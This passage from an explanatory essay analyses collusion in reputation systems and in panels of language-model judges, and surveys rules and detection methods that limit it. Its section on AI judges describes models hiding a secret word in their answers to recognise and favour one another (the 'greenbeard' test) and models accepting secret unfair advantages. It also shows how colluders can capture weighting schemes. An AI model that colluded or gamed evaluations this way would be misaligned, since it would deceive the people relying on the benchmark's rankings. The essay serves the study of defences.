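One person can be both the endorser and the cheat by using more than one account. In another of Traupman's simulations, the attackers endorsed fake accounts that they could use to cheat other traders and then discard, while their main accounts kept a clean record. The trusted users' fake accounts had, on average, nine times the score of other attackers' fake accounts. A trusted user lost only about 5 per cent of its own score by creating them. The attack is therefore most dangerous when trusted users carry it out.

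Despite these findings, *Using Trust and Reputation for Detecting Groups of Colluded Agents* (Cotronei, 2025) lists EigenTrust among the most effective approaches to detecting malicious agents.

### Posing as the consensus

Colluders cannot pass weight to one another under agreement weighting, because each judge earns weight by matching the rest of the panel. They can still take control if the estimate the method scores judges against comes close to their verdicts. The three copies of one model in the earlier panel did this by accident. Those copies made up a majority, but a smaller group can succeed if the honest judges disagree with each other.

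Suppose five honest judges and four colluders choose between two answers to each of many questions, and the colluders always vote together for the wrong one. The wrong answer gets at least five of the nine votes whenever one or more honest judges make a mistake. If each honest judge is right 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others, this happens on about 92 per cent of the questions.

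Dawid and Skene's method starts from these majority verdicts. It rates the colluders as excellent because they match the verdicts 92 per cent of the time. Each honest judge matches only 48 per cent of the time, so the method rates that judge as slightly worse than a coin toss. In the next round the colluders outweigh everyone else, and the method settles on the wrong answer to every question.

The same four colluders fail if the honest judges are right 90 per cent of the time. A mistake by an honest judge then gives the colluders a majority on only 41 per cent of the questions. Each honest judge matches the majority verdict 69 per cent of the time and so gains weight, and the next round corrects nearly all the wrong verdicts. Agreement weighting increases the advantage of whichever side does better in the first round. A united minority has its best chance on hard questions, where the honest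 judges are most divided and the panel most needs help.

Colluders can also take control by agreeing with the honest judges almost all the time. Suppose ten judges score 100 answers, and an iterative filter weights each judge in inverse proportion to its average squared distance from the current estimate. Nine judges are honest, and their scores have independent random errors with a standard deviation of one point. The tenth copies the average of the other nine on 99 answers and gives the remaining answer a 10. The honest judges give that answer an average of 4, so the plain average of all ten scores is 4.6.

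The copied scores make the dishonest judge look very accurate. Their average squared distance from the plain average is 0.29, compared with about 0.89 for an honest judge's scores, so the dishonest judge's weight rises from 10 to 25 per cent. The extra weight moves the estimate for the favoured answer towards 10, which makes the dishonest judge look even more accurate. Its weight reaches 49 per cent after five rounds and 97 per cent after twelve, and the favoured answer's score approaches 10. Under equal weighting, this judge could have raised the score by only 0.6 points.

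The attack requires the judge to know or predict the others' ratings, which is easiest where evaluators can see earlier ratings before giving their own. The judge must also lie very rarely. If it gave a 10 to two such answers instead of one, its weight would stop rising at about 17 per cent, and the two answers would each score about 5.

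## Collusion and shared bias among language-model judges

Language-model judges can produce the same pattern of endorsements as deliberate colluders without any plan to manipulate the result. If three models from one company rate one another's answers unusually highly, they may be coordinating, for example through a signal hidden in their answers. But each may instead favour text that resembles its own, including the other two models' answers. Or their training may have taught them the same idea of a good answer, which they apply honestly and which their own answers tend to fit.

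One way to tell these explanations apart is to imagine changing the answers. Removing the hidden signal would end the coordination. If the judges merely prefer familiar text, rewriting an answer in an unfamiliar style with the same content would remove its advantage. Honest agreement would survive both changes because it depends on the points an answer makes.

A colluding group favours its members regardless of merit. Judges that coordinate do this, and so, to a lesser degree, do judges that prefer familiar text. Judges that merely agree aren't colluding, although their shared opinion may still be wrong. Endorsement weighting can't distinguish these cases, because the endorsement matrix records who endorses whom but not why.

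### The greenbeard test

EigenBench hides who wrote each answer from the judges, but a model could get round this by putting a secret signal in its answers and voting for any answer that contains it. Chang and colleagues call this the greenbeard effect, after a hypothetical gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them help anyone else who has one. To test it, they gave GPT 4.1 Mini three ordinary personas (neutral, corporate and Taoist), then added between zero and five copies of a greenbeard persona, which had instructions to use the secret word "plebeian" and to prefer answers containing it.

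The greenbeards' scores rose rapidly as their number grew. The scores of the three ordinary personas hardly changed, even when the greenbeards outnumbered them, but the researchers had rescaled those scores to the three personas' own average. The three would have received the same scores whether they together held 60 per cent of the total weight or 6 per cent, provided they divided it in the same proportions. The greenbeards therefore did little to change how the ordinary personas compared with one another, but the three personas' loss of weight as a group cannot be read from the plotted scores.

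The greenbeards also sometimes ignored the instruction to prefer their own side's answers. Chang and colleagues expect that, with a more forceful prompt, the greenbeards would dominate the ranking once they became a majority.

The earlier formula for a group's total weight suggests that fully obedient greenbeards might not need a majority of the judges to get most of the weight. Suppose two of five judges are greenbeards, and the other three have no preference and so give the greenbeards 40 per cent of their endorsement. If the greenbeards give only 5 per cent of their own endorsement to the other three, they get 0.4/(0.4 + 0.05) of the total weight, or about 89 per cent. EigenBench's standard version has no restarts to limit this. Real greenbeards might get less weight, because ordinary judges could mark down answers that contain an odd word.

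Models sometimes collude without being told to. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026), ten of the twelve models tested accepted a secret and explicitly unfair advantage almost every time they were offered one.

### Do models prefer their own answers?

Many studies have found that models favour their own answers. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports self-preference in every model it tested that handles both images and text, though relatively little in GPT-4o. But a model that writes better answers than its rivals ought to prefer its own. Researchers can allow for this by counting only cases where the judge's own answer is worse.

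Even then, the result may not be due to favouritism. A judge that got a question wrong is often poor at assessing other answers to it, and may choose its own wrong answer because it can't tell which is better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) added a control for this. It compared how likely a judge was to choose its own inferior answer over a better one with how likely it was to choose another model's inferior answer to the same question. Only the difference between the two probabilities counts as self-preference.

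On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Qwen 2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers an average 62 per cent chance of winning. It gave other models' wrong answers a chance of about 43 per cent, so confusion accounts for most of the 62 per cent and self-preference for the remaining 19 points.

Across 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for an average of 89.6 per cent of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. In about half of the experiments, the remainder was no longer statistically significant. The remainder varied widely between models. Among the Qwen 2.5 models on MMLU, it rose steadily with size, from 3 points for the smallest to 19 for the largest, although the largest had only 50 wrong answers to test. GPT-4 showed the opposite bias on news summaries, where its own inferior summaries did 18 to 23 points worse than other models' inferior ones.

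Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models choose story ingredients instead of writing text. Ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each made 30 selections of 20 ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. Each model then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made them.

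Seven of the ten judges gave higher average ratings to their own selections. The largest gap was 1.09 points, for Kimi K2.6, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the severity of each judge, and left out two judges that gave almost everything the same ratings, the average self-preference was 0.003 points. With those two judges included, it was 0.18 points, but the effect was not significant when the analysis allowed self-preference to vary between judges.

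### Preference for related models

A rule that stops models from judging their own answers would still let them judge answers from closely related models. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured judges' preference for such answers in four families of openly available models. For each of 194 prompts, judges from every family compared answers from every pair of families, in both orders. This produced 9,312 verdicts, none on a judge's own output.

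Awuni and colleagues measured family preference by holding the answers fixed and comparing the judges. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others is misleading here, because the result mostly reflects the quality of the answers. By that measure, the Qwen judge was heavily biased and the Yi judge was not biased at all, but Qwen's answers were the strongest overall and Yi's were the weakest. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that each family won, with ties counted as half a win. The last column gives the misleading measure, in percentage points.

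| Family judged | Own family's judge | Other three judges | Same-family preference | Own family minus others, same judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3 | 45.9 | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0 | 54.4 | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7 | 42.1 | 7.6 | −0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2 | 50.9 | 3.4 | 5.6 |

The average preference was 6.7 points. It did not shrink when Awuni and colleagues adjusted for two human annotators' verdicts on the answers where the annotators agreed.

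The true family preference may be larger than the measured one. Judges changed their choice in 55.4 per cent of pairs when the order of the answers was reversed, and the study counted those pairs as ties, as EigenBench does. This removes the effect of position but also hides any family preference in those pairs. Among the pairs with consistent verdicts, the preference was 21.1 points, but some judges contributed a disproportionate share of these pairs, so the figure isn't a reliable correction.

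Other studies differ on which judges favour models from their own families. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 as judges of 40 personality traits. On average, switching from the Gemini judge to the Claude judge slightly lowered the Gemini models' scores and raised the Claude models', which is consistent with family preference. The shift was significant on 17 traits for the Gemini models and 13 for the Claude models.

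*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found that judges did not consistently favor models from their own family. Its Gemini judge gave written descriptions higher scores than its GPT judge did, but the difference was larger for GPT-5.4 (0.10) than for Gemini (0.07).

Endorsement weighting does little to amplify a mild preference among judges for their own family, but it strongly amplifies outright collusion. Suppose half of a panel belongs to one family and all the answers are equally good. The other judges divide their endorsement evenly, while the family's judges give 56.7 per cent of theirs to their own side. The family then receives 53.6 per cent of the weight, hardly more than the 53.3 per cent it would receive under equal weighting. If the family's judges gave their own side 95 per cent, it would receive 91 per cent of the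 weight, compared with 72.5 per cent under equal weighting.

If the other half of the panel were a second family with the same bias, the two biases would cancel. Awuni and colleagues therefore advise against letting one candidate's family dominate the judges. In 18.5 per cent of comparisons, panels in which a judge shared a family with one of the candidates reached a different outcome from a panel balanced across all four families. Some of these differences were not due to favouritism, since any change of judges will alter some close results.

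### Style and shared beliefs

Judges may favour related models because they find the writing familiar. A language model assigns a higher probability to text it finds more predictable. In Awuni and colleagues' study, the judges gave the text of related models about twice the probability, per word or part of a word, that they gave other text. Accounting for this difference reduced the measured preference for related models by 61 per cent. The researchers caution that this does not prove familiarity is the cause. Something else could make related answers both easier to predict and better liked.

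Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested the role of style by rewording answers to reading-comprehension questions. Judges chose between two answers, exactly one of which was correct. When two words in a judge's own wrong answer were replaced with synonyms, the judge became less likely to recognise it as its own and less likely to choose it. Similar changes had much less effect on judges comparing two other models' answers, so damage to the text probably explains little of the result.

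Self-preference increased when the researchers had each judge paraphrase its competitor's answer, so that both answers would read as though the judge had written them. They had expected this more thorough disguise to work better. With little difference in style left, the judge tended to choose the answer whose content it agreed with, which was usually its own.

This result shows how hard it is to separate favouritism from honest judgement. A judge that chooses the answer it judges correct is doing its job, even if that answer is wrong. Models with similar training may make the same mistakes, and will then endorse one another's wrong answers even when they cannot tell who wrote them. On a panel, this has the same effect as the shared errors that mislead agreement weighting.

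Belief probably doesn't fully explain self-preference, though. Roytburg and colleagues repeated their test using only replacement answers that made the same mistake as the judge's own. If belief were the only cause, judges should have favored both versions of the mistake equally, but the results were consistent with the main ones, though less certain.

Mahbub and Feng also put a model's style in conflict with its beliefs by attaching each model's explanation to the other model's answer. Three of the stronger models accepted a competitor's correct answer more often when it came with an explanation they had written. This may be partly because strong models tend to write better explanations.

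Related models may share weaknesses as judges, too. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) had a second model check the verdicts of Qwen 2.5 72B when the material contained misleading cues. When the cues were false appeals to authority, a checker from the same family raised accuracy from 66.5 to 74 per cent. GPT-4o did better than the related checker on three of the four kinds of cue. Shared weaknesses within the Qwen family could explain this, but GPT-4o may simply have been the better checker.

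### Names and labels

What a judge is told about authorship also affects its ratings. In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues took story selections that a judge had rated about equally and showed them to it again, labeled either as its own or as the work of "another language model". The same selection scored 0.43 points higher on the seven-point scale when it was labeled as the judge's own. Whether the label was true made no significant difference.

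All ten judges rated work higher when it was labeled as their own than when it was labeled as someone else's. Six raised their ratings for work labeled as their own and lowered them for work labeled as someone else's. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised its ratings for its "own" work, by 0.28 points, and GPT-5.5 only lowered its ratings for others' work, by 0.34. When the ten models judged research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall rating by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale but lowered the feasibility rating by 0.12, so the label did not raise every rating.

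The model named as a text's author also affects the score. Chae and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Muskan Saraf and colleagues in which three commercial models rated blog posts with true, false or no author labels. The name Claude raised scores and the name Gemini lowered them. This made Claude appear biased in its own favour and Gemini biased against itself, though both may have been responding to the models' reputations.

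There is less evidence about whether a model's origin affects how judges treat its work. In an informal experiment, three openly available models decided whether to accept identical pieces of code or test them first, with different models named as the author. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b became more cautious whichever model was named, but least so with OpenAI names. Qwen3.6-27B, given English instructions, trusted Anthropic's models most and its own family least. None of the three consistently favoured models from its own country. These preferences may not be stable, because the experiment used only 63 pieces of code and Qwen's responses changed when the instructions were in Polish or Chinese.

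### What blinding prevents

EigenBench does not tell the judges which model wrote each answer. This removes the effect of names and labels, which in Chae and colleagues' experiments was far larger than the self-preference that remained without labels. It also means that colluders need another way to recognise one another. EigenBench hides the criteria from the answering models too, which makes it harder for a model to tailor its answers to them, though a developer who knows the criteria can train a model to meet them in advance.

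Blinding does not stop a judge from inferring an answer's author from the answer itself. Even the story selections, which contained no writing by the models, had a recognisable pattern. Given examples of each model's choices, a simple statistical program identified which model had made a selection 50.7 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The judges showed no sign of using this pattern to favour themselves, but written answers contain many more clues, and colluders can add their own, as the greenbeards did with a single word.

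An outside model could rewrite every answer before the judges see it. Chae and colleagues did this with their research proposals to reduce differences in style. Rewriting might also remove a secret word, but it would not reliably remove a signal in the content, such as a specific piece of advice that every colluder includes. Rewriting could also alter the trait that the judges are supposed to assess, because much of what makes an answer kind or plainspoken is in its wording. The judges may then be assessing the rewriter as much as the author.

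Hiding who wrote each answer does not change the verdicts of judges who agree honestly, because those verdicts never depended on authorship. Correcting a mistake that related models share requires either judges with different training or evidence from outside the panel.

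## Rules that limit what a colluding group can gain

Hiding authorship does not stop colluders who recognise one another by a secret signal. A panel's organisers can also change the rule that turns endorsements into weights, so that colluders gain less by endorsing one another. The effect depends first on whether the rule treats every evaluator alike.

### Copying the honest evaluators

In the earlier example with three evaluators, Ben had the lowest weight, 0.2, while Ann and Cora had 0.4 each. Suppose Ben opens three new accounts, Ann 2, Ben 2 and Cora 2, and has them endorse one another exactly as the originals do. Nobody else endorses them. The network now consists of two identical halves, so a rule that uses only the pattern of endorsements must give Ann 2 and Cora 2 the same scores as Ann and Cora. Ben now controls two of the four accounts tied for the highest score.

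Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (2005) that no symmetric rule is sybilproof. Loiseau (2016) sets out the conditions in *Network Economics*. A rule is symmetric if renaming the evaluators changes only the names attached to the scores. An attacker may split one account into several and divide the endorsement it receives among them in any way, as long as the total stays the same. A rule is rank-sybilproof if no such split lets any of the attacker's accounts catch up with an evaluator who ranked above the attacker before the split. Every symmetric rule fails this test, even if the attacker may add only one account, except a rule that gives everybody the same score whatever the endorsements.

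PageRank with equal restarts is symmetric, so the theorem applies to it. But Hopcroft and Sheldon point out that the standard is very strict because it forbids any improvement in rank through fake accounts. A rule can fail this standard and still keep the attacker's gain small.

The theorem doesn't apply to a rule that treats some evaluators differently from the start, as EigenTrust does with its anchors. EigenTrust is not symmetric under the usual definition, because swapping an anchor with another evaluator would change the scores. Traupman classes it as symmetric because every user relies on the same list of anchors. Treating some evaluators differently is necessary for complete protection but not sufficient. In Traupman's simulations, attackers could still profit from fake accounts when EigenTrust had anchors.

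Nasrulin and colleagues conjecture more broadly that no reputation system can simultaneously resist fake identities, handle every kind of contribution and avoid relying on particular trusted parties. A system that uses anchors gives up the third property.

### Anchors

The benefit of anchors follows from the earlier formula for a colluding group's total weight. In the example, 20 of 100 judges colluded, endorsed only one another and received 5 per cent of the honest judges' endorsement. With a restart probability of 0.15 and restarts shared equally among all judges, they held 0.377 of the weight. If all the restarted weight goes to honest anchors instead, k is 0 and the total becomes

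x = (1 − a)e / ((1 − a)e + a)

This gives 0.221. Raising the restart probability to 0.5 brings it down to 0.048.

Restarting from honest anchors also stops fake identities from collecting restarted weight. With equal restarts, adding 700 fake identities raised the group's total to 0.92. With honest anchors, the total stays at 0.221 no matter how many the group adds, unless the fake identities win some endorsement from honest judges.

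The group still gains by colluding. It would have had 0.0425 of the weight without colluding, so at a restart probability of 0.15, collusion still multiplies its share by 5.2. Anchors reduce the group's share but not its incentive to collude. Only the higher restart probability weakens that incentive, by cutting the gain factor to 1.9.

The drawback is that the scores lean towards the anchors' views. If the anchors all like flattery, for example, the panel will tend to reward it. At a restart probability of 0.15, the anchors' guaranteed weight and the endorsements they give supply about 28 per cent of all weight. At 0.5 they supply 75 per cent. A judge whom the anchors have never met, or whose merits they do not recognise, can then get little weight however highly the other judges rate it.

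An anchor may also join the colluders. The table shows the group's total if there are five anchors with equal shares of the restarted weight and one of them is captured in this way:

| Restart probability | All five anchors honest | One anchor captured |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.221 | 0.377 |
| 0.30 | 0.104 | 0.284 |
| 0.50 | 0.048 | 0.238 |

At a restart probability of 0.15, a colluding group that captures one anchor, or trusted member, regains the total weight it had with equal restarts. A higher restart probability still reduces the group's total, but not below 0.2, the captured anchor's share of the restarted weight. Traupman calls the power of these trusted members "an invitation for corruption".

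TrustRank, which Zoltán Gyöngyi, Hector Garcia-Molina and Jan Pedersen proposed in 2004 to fight web spam, applies the same idea to PageRank. It gives the restarted weight only to a set of pages known to be good. A new spam page therefore gets no weight just for existing, but a good page also gets none if no chain of links leads to it from the trusted set.

Because anchors can be corrupted, Traupman makes the person who asks for a score the starting point, so each user gets a separate set of reputations. Capturing one anchor then misleads only one user. This suits a marketplace, where each buyer makes a separate decision, but people who run a benchmark with one ranking for everybody still have to choose whose point of view to adopt.

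### People as anchors

On a panel of language models, the anchors can be people. Chang and colleagues describe a version of EigenBench that mixes human judges' rows of endorsements into the calculation with chosen probabilities. If human i has the row h_i and the probability a_i, one way to write this is

t = (1 − a)tC + Σ_i a_i h_i

where a is the sum of the human probabilities. In most rounds of the rotating judgeship, the current model chooses the next judge. In the rest, a person chooses. The people's rows replace the fixed list p, so the restarted weight goes to the models whose answers people prefer, and nobody has to pick trustworthy models in advance.

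k is now the share of the humans' endorsement that the colluding group receives. It won't usually be zero, since the colluders may write some good answers. If people give the group 5 per cent, as the honest models do, its total is 0.260 at a restart probability of 0.15 and 0.095 at 0.5. Adding fake models does not change these totals unless people like their answers. A secret word that greenbeards use to recognise each other means nothing to a human judge. But flattery may work on people as well as on models, which would raise k.

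How heavily a panel can rely on people depends on how much time they have. In the kindness experiment, about 400 verdicts from each person still left a lot of chance variation in the human rows. At a restart probability of 0.5, such rows would directly supply half of the total weight. Each new model would also need human verdicts before it could receive any of that half.

### Counting only the first visit

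Anchors leave the loops among colluders in place. Loops pay because every return by the walker who follows the endorsements adds to a judge's weight. Hopcroft and Sheldon propose counting only whether the walker reaches the judge at all before the next restart. Their score for evaluator v is

rep(v) = Pr(H < J)

where H is the number of steps the walker takes to reach v for the first time after a restart, and J is the step at which the next restart comes. They call the method hitting time, because this probability determines how long the walker takes, on average, to hit v.

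An evaluator's own endorsements affect the walk only after the walker has arrived, by which time the evaluator has already scored. No change to them can raise its score. PageRank is closely related:

PageRank weight of v = a × rep(v) / (probability of a restart before the walker returns to v)

If no endorsements lead back to v, the probability in the denominator is 1. If v and one partner endorse only each other, that probability drops to 1 − 0.85², which explains the 3.6-fold gain from the two-page loop. The gain disappears when the score is rep(v) alone.

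An evaluator can still improve its rank by lowering others' scores. Suppose u scores 0.10 and v scores 0.18, and half of v's score comes from walks that reach v through u. If u stops making endorsements that lead to v, v's score falls to 0.09 and u moves ahead. Loiseau gives a theorem that under every symmetric rule in which a new endorsement never lowers the recipient's rank, some evaluator can gain rank by misreporting its opinion of others.

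Hopcroft and Sheldon prove limits on this tactic. An evaluator using it cannot overtake anyone who scores at least twice as much. With a restart probability of 0.15, it can catch up with or overtake at most 13 evaluators who score at least one and a half times as much. It can take from others only the part of their score that it supplied.

The same limits apply to a group if its score is the probability that the walker reaches any member. Colluders cannot raise that probability, but they can direct it towards a favourite. Suppose ten colluders would each score 0.01, from separate walks. If the other nine endorse only the tenth, its score rises to 0.01 + 9 × 0.01 × 0.85, or about 0.087. Spies can therefore pass most of their score to a cheat, as they can in EigenTrust.

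Nasrulin and colleagues describe another attack, in which the attacker links fake accounts in a long chain. A walk that enters the chain visits one account after another, and each first visit counts. If the first account scores r and each later account scores 0.85 times the one before it, the total approaches 6.7r. Nasrulin and colleagues count this as a vulnerability of hitting time even when all walks start from a trusted source. But the total cannot exceed r/a, the same limit as for loops under PageRank.

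Hitting time is therefore a good defence when the scores decide who ranks first. It helps much less when they serve as voting weights, because a group that controls the whole chain can combine its members' scores.

An evaluator can also raise its score by creating fake accounts that receive restarts. Suppose an evaluator with a score of 0.01 creates enough fakes to attract a tenth of all restarts, and each fake endorses only that evaluator. The evaluator's score rises to 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.85, or 0.094. Hopcroft and Sheldon prove that fake accounts can raise their creator's score only by collecting restarts, so giving every restart to trusted evaluators prevents this gain.

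The method takes more computing than PageRank. Hopcroft and Sheldon run a PageRank calculation, then simulate random walks from each evaluator to estimate the chance that a walk returns to its starting point. By their formula, getting within 10 per cent of the right answer with 95 per cent confidence takes about 7,400 walks for each evaluator. That is a lot of computing for the web but a trivial amount for a panel of 15 judges.

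Traupman cancels the benefit of loops in a different way, with a score called Relative Rank. It compares a user's EigenTrust score with the best scores among users who have received the same number of ratings, positive and negative together. Ratings from fake accounts add to that number, so the attacker has to match users with more ratings. Users outside the trusted set did not raise their Relative Rank by exchanging endorsements with fake accounts. Relative Rank also counts negative ratings against a user, whereas EigenTrust discards them. A small panel lacks enough users with similar records to set a standard for the comparison.

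### Limits on how much trust can flow

Another family of rules treats each endorsement as a pipe whose capacity is the size of the endorsement. An evaluator's score is the largest flow that the pipes can carry to it from a trusted source. If honest evaluators endorse an attacker with a total capacity of 3, neither the attacker nor any fake account behind it can score more than 3, however they endorse one another.

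Published accounts disagree about how much this max-flow rule guarantees. Loiseau reports that it is value-sybilproof, meaning that none of the attacker's accounts can score higher than the attacker originally did, but not rank-sybilproof. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) call it both in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*. A small example supports Loiseau. Pipes run from the source to the attacker (capacity 3), from the source to an honest rival (capacity 2), and from the attacker to the rival (capacity 2). The rival scores 4 and the attacker 3. If the attacker withdraws its endorsement of the rival, the rival drops to 2 and the attacker ranks first with its own score unchanged.

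The group's total score is the larger problem for a panel. If 1,000 fake accounts are connected through the same pipe, each can score 3, because the rule calculates every score separately. Stannat and colleagues therefore judge rules by dividing the sum of the attacker's scores by the score its honest work would earn. They call an attack strongly beneficial if this ratio grows without limit as the attacker adds accounts. Max-flow allows such attacks.

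The remedy is to make all the accounts share the flow. *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (Tran, Min and colleagues, 2009) does this with SumUp, a system for counting votes on online content. With high probability, SumUp limits the number of bogus votes to the number of attack edges, the links from honest users to the attacker's accounts. An attacker with 1,000 fake accounts and five such links can cast about five bogus votes.

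This works where people are careful about whom they link to. It would not suit EigenBench without changes, because every judge there gives every model some endorsement. Each fake model would have a link from every honest judge, and the cap would be too high to matter. The organisers would first have to ignore all endorsements below some threshold. Flow calculations also take a lot of computing time on large networks, and Traupman found no evidence that a faster approximate version would work on a network the size of the web.

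PathRank scores an evaluator only by the shortest path of endorsements from the trusted source, where a stronger endorsement makes a shorter step. Paths from the source reach an attacker's fake evaluators only through the attacker, so they cannot be shorter than the attacker's own. Loiseau lists PathRank as both value-sybilproof and rank-sybilproof. Because PathRank ignores all other paths, an evaluator with one strong endorsement can outrank another whom twenty evaluators endorse slightly less strongly, and a single mistake by a well-placed endorser goes uncorrected.

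### Trust that fades with distance

MeritRank, by Nasrulin and colleagues, allows attackers some gain but is designed to limit it relative to the reputation they earn honestly. It starts all walks from a chosen evaluator and reduces reputation in two ways. Transitivity decay reduces it with each further step from the start. Connectivity decay reduces the scores of evaluators that the walks reach only through a single point, as is typical of fake accounts clustered behind one real account.

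Transitivity decay works like a restart probability. The chain of fakes described above can collect 6.7 times the score of its first account if reputation loses 15 per cent at each step, but only twice that score if it loses 50 per cent. Honest chains lose reputation at the same rate. An honest evaluator five steps from the start receives 44 per cent of the reputation sent towards it when the loss is 15 per cent, but only 3 per cent when the loss is 50 per cent, so stronger protection leaves newcomers at the edge of the network with less reputation. Connectivity decay likewise penalises an honest newcomer whom only one person has introduced.

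Nasrulin and colleagues tested these rules on more than 150 weeks of interactions in MakerDAO, an organisation whose members jointly run a cryptocurrency lending system. They report that both kinds of decay gave high tolerance to fake identities. A third kind, which makes older contributions count for less, made the system easier to attack.

### Endorsements that the rule leaves out

A panel can also refuse to count some endorsements. The simplest case is self-endorsement, which EigenBench allows. With a restart probability of 0.15, a judge that gives all its endorsement to itself multiplies its weight by up to 6.7. Setting the diagonal of the endorsement matrix to zero and rescaling each row prevents this. The panel also loses each judge's honest opinion of its own answers, but that loss is small. A judge can still multiply its weight by 3.6 if it and a partner give all their endorsement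 to each other.

Organisers who know which models belong together can leave out all endorsements within each company or family. In the example, this raises the colluding group's d to 1, since members can then endorse only outsiders. With honest anchors and a restart probability of 0.15, the group's total falls from 0.221 to 0.041, slightly less than if its members had judged as the others do. No other change to the example lowers the total as much at such a low restart probability. The rule works only if organisers know which models are related, so a party can avoid it by hiding its ownership of several models. It also discards honest praise, which matters if a company's judges are the only ones able to appreciate its best model's answers.

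EigenTrust++, which Xinxin Fan and colleagues published in 2012, gives suspect endorsements less weight instead of excluding them. It compares two peers' ratings of the others they have both dealt with, and passes less trust between them if those ratings differ. This targets spies, who praise cheats that honest peers have rated badly. The comparison works only if the two peers have dealt with enough of the same others. A spy can also protect itself by rating everyone honestly except one cheat, because one false rating has little effect when the rest match those of honest peers.

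### Agreement between opponents

Similar ratings may come from good judgement, but they may also come from a shared bias or a secret agreement. Some systems therefore give extra credit when raters who usually disagree support the same thing. The best-known example is Community Notes on the social network X, where volunteers write notes to correct misleading posts and rate one another's notes. As Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, describes it, the calculation separates the raters' viewpoints from the appreciation they share. The basic form of the model predicts user u's rating of note n as

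μ + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n

Here μ is the average rating, i_u is how generously the user rates in general, and f_u and f_n are the positions of the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints. The product f_u f_n is positive when the user and the note lean the same way. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's appeal after allowing for viewpoint, and the platform uses it to decide whether to show the note.

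Suppose 80 raters lean left and 20 lean right, with positions of 1 and −1, and all are equally generous. Note A is approved by 90 per cent of the left and 10 per cent of the right, and note B by 70 per cent of each. A has the higher plain average, at 74 per cent to B's 70. In the model, a note's appeal plus the average μ equals the midpoint between the two sides' approval rates, so B leads by 0.70 to 0.50. The left cannot reverse this by recruiting more supporters, because A's score would rise only to 0.55 even if every rater on the left approved of it.

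Colluders can beat the rule by joining both sides. Twenty fake accounts could vote with the right on ordinary notes until the model places them there, then approve of note A. The right's approval of A would rise from 10 to 55 per cent, lifting A's score to 0.725, ahead of B's. Twenty accounts are enough because the right has only 20 genuine raters, so colluders would naturally infiltrate the smaller side.

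A correct note that one side dislikes may also never gain enough support. Prost raises the same problem for science. Ignoring a research community's opinion of its own work discards expertise, but giving that opinion too much weight encourages echo chambers. He also considers identifying communities from their interactions alone, and deciding how to treat people who belong to several, to be open problems.

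A panel of language models could apply the idea by rewarding answers that judges from several model families endorse. But different families can share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, and their agreement would then look like evidence of quality.

### Taking the lowest of several scores

Each of these rules has an attack that defeats it, but an attack on one may fail against another. Prost borrows an idea from medicine, where doctors combine HIV drugs because a mutation that protects the virus from one class of drug does not protect it from the others. A reputation system can similarly measure several signals and use the lowest as the score, so that an attacker gains nothing by raising one signal while another stays low.

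Suppose a judge is scored on two signals, its endorsements from peers and its agreement with human checks. Its honest scores are 0.3 and 0.5, so the minimum is 0.3 and the average is 0.4. Each 0.1 it adds to the first score by colluding lowers the second by 0.02. The minimum is highest, at about 0.47, when the two scores are equal, and it falls if the judge colludes further. The average keeps rising and reaches 0.68 when the first score is 1.

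Prost proves a general version, assuming each manipulation changes every signal in proportion to how much the attacker uses it. If some mixture of manipulations raises every signal by more than the attacker loses by using it, taking the minimum offers no protection, because the attacker can keep gaining by doing more. If no such mixture exists, the net gain cannot exceed the gap between the highest and lowest signals the attacker would get honestly. In the example, that gap is 0.2 and the gain is about 0.17. If the honest scores were swapped, so that human checks gave the lower one, collusion would gain nothing.

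The protection therefore depends on choosing signals that an attacker cannot raise together. Anyone who can forge likes can raise both the number of likes and the number of replies that receive more likes than the original post, so these two counts are not separate protections. Fake accounts let an attacker raise many signals at once and multiply any allowance the system gives each account. Prost concludes that limits on activity work only if new identities require money or some other resource.

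He built these ideas into the design of MagMell, a system for ranking scientific papers and their authors without a journal or central operator, and simulated its scoring on synthetic data. MagMell has ten indicators in five families, one of which rewards support from outside a paper's own community. Under minimum aggregation, networks of fake identities, collusion rings and floods of generated papers all lost rank once the manipulation went beyond a small scale. The rule gives little protection below that scale.

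For honest accounts, the correlation between rank and quality was lower. Using the minimum should lose some accuracy, because it depends on whichever signal happens to be lowest. An honest author with nine excellent signals and one that is low by chance ranks with mediocre authors. If ten signals measured the same quality with independent errors of the same size, their minimum would have almost twice as much chance variation as their average.

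MagMell lets assessors stake some of their reputation on a judgement and rewards them if later evidence supports it. In the simulations, however, evidence that would settle a criticism seldom became available. Prost has not implemented the full system and says its effectiveness in practice has yet to be established.

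## Detecting colluding evaluators

Rules that limit collusion apply to everyone, so they disadvantage honest judges too. For example, a high restart probability pushes the scores towards the anchors' views. If organisers knew which judges were colluding, they could discount those judges without affecting the others. They can rarely observe an agreement between judges directly, so they look for signs of one in the endorsements, in the weights, and in verdicts on answers whose quality they already know.

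### Varying the restart probability

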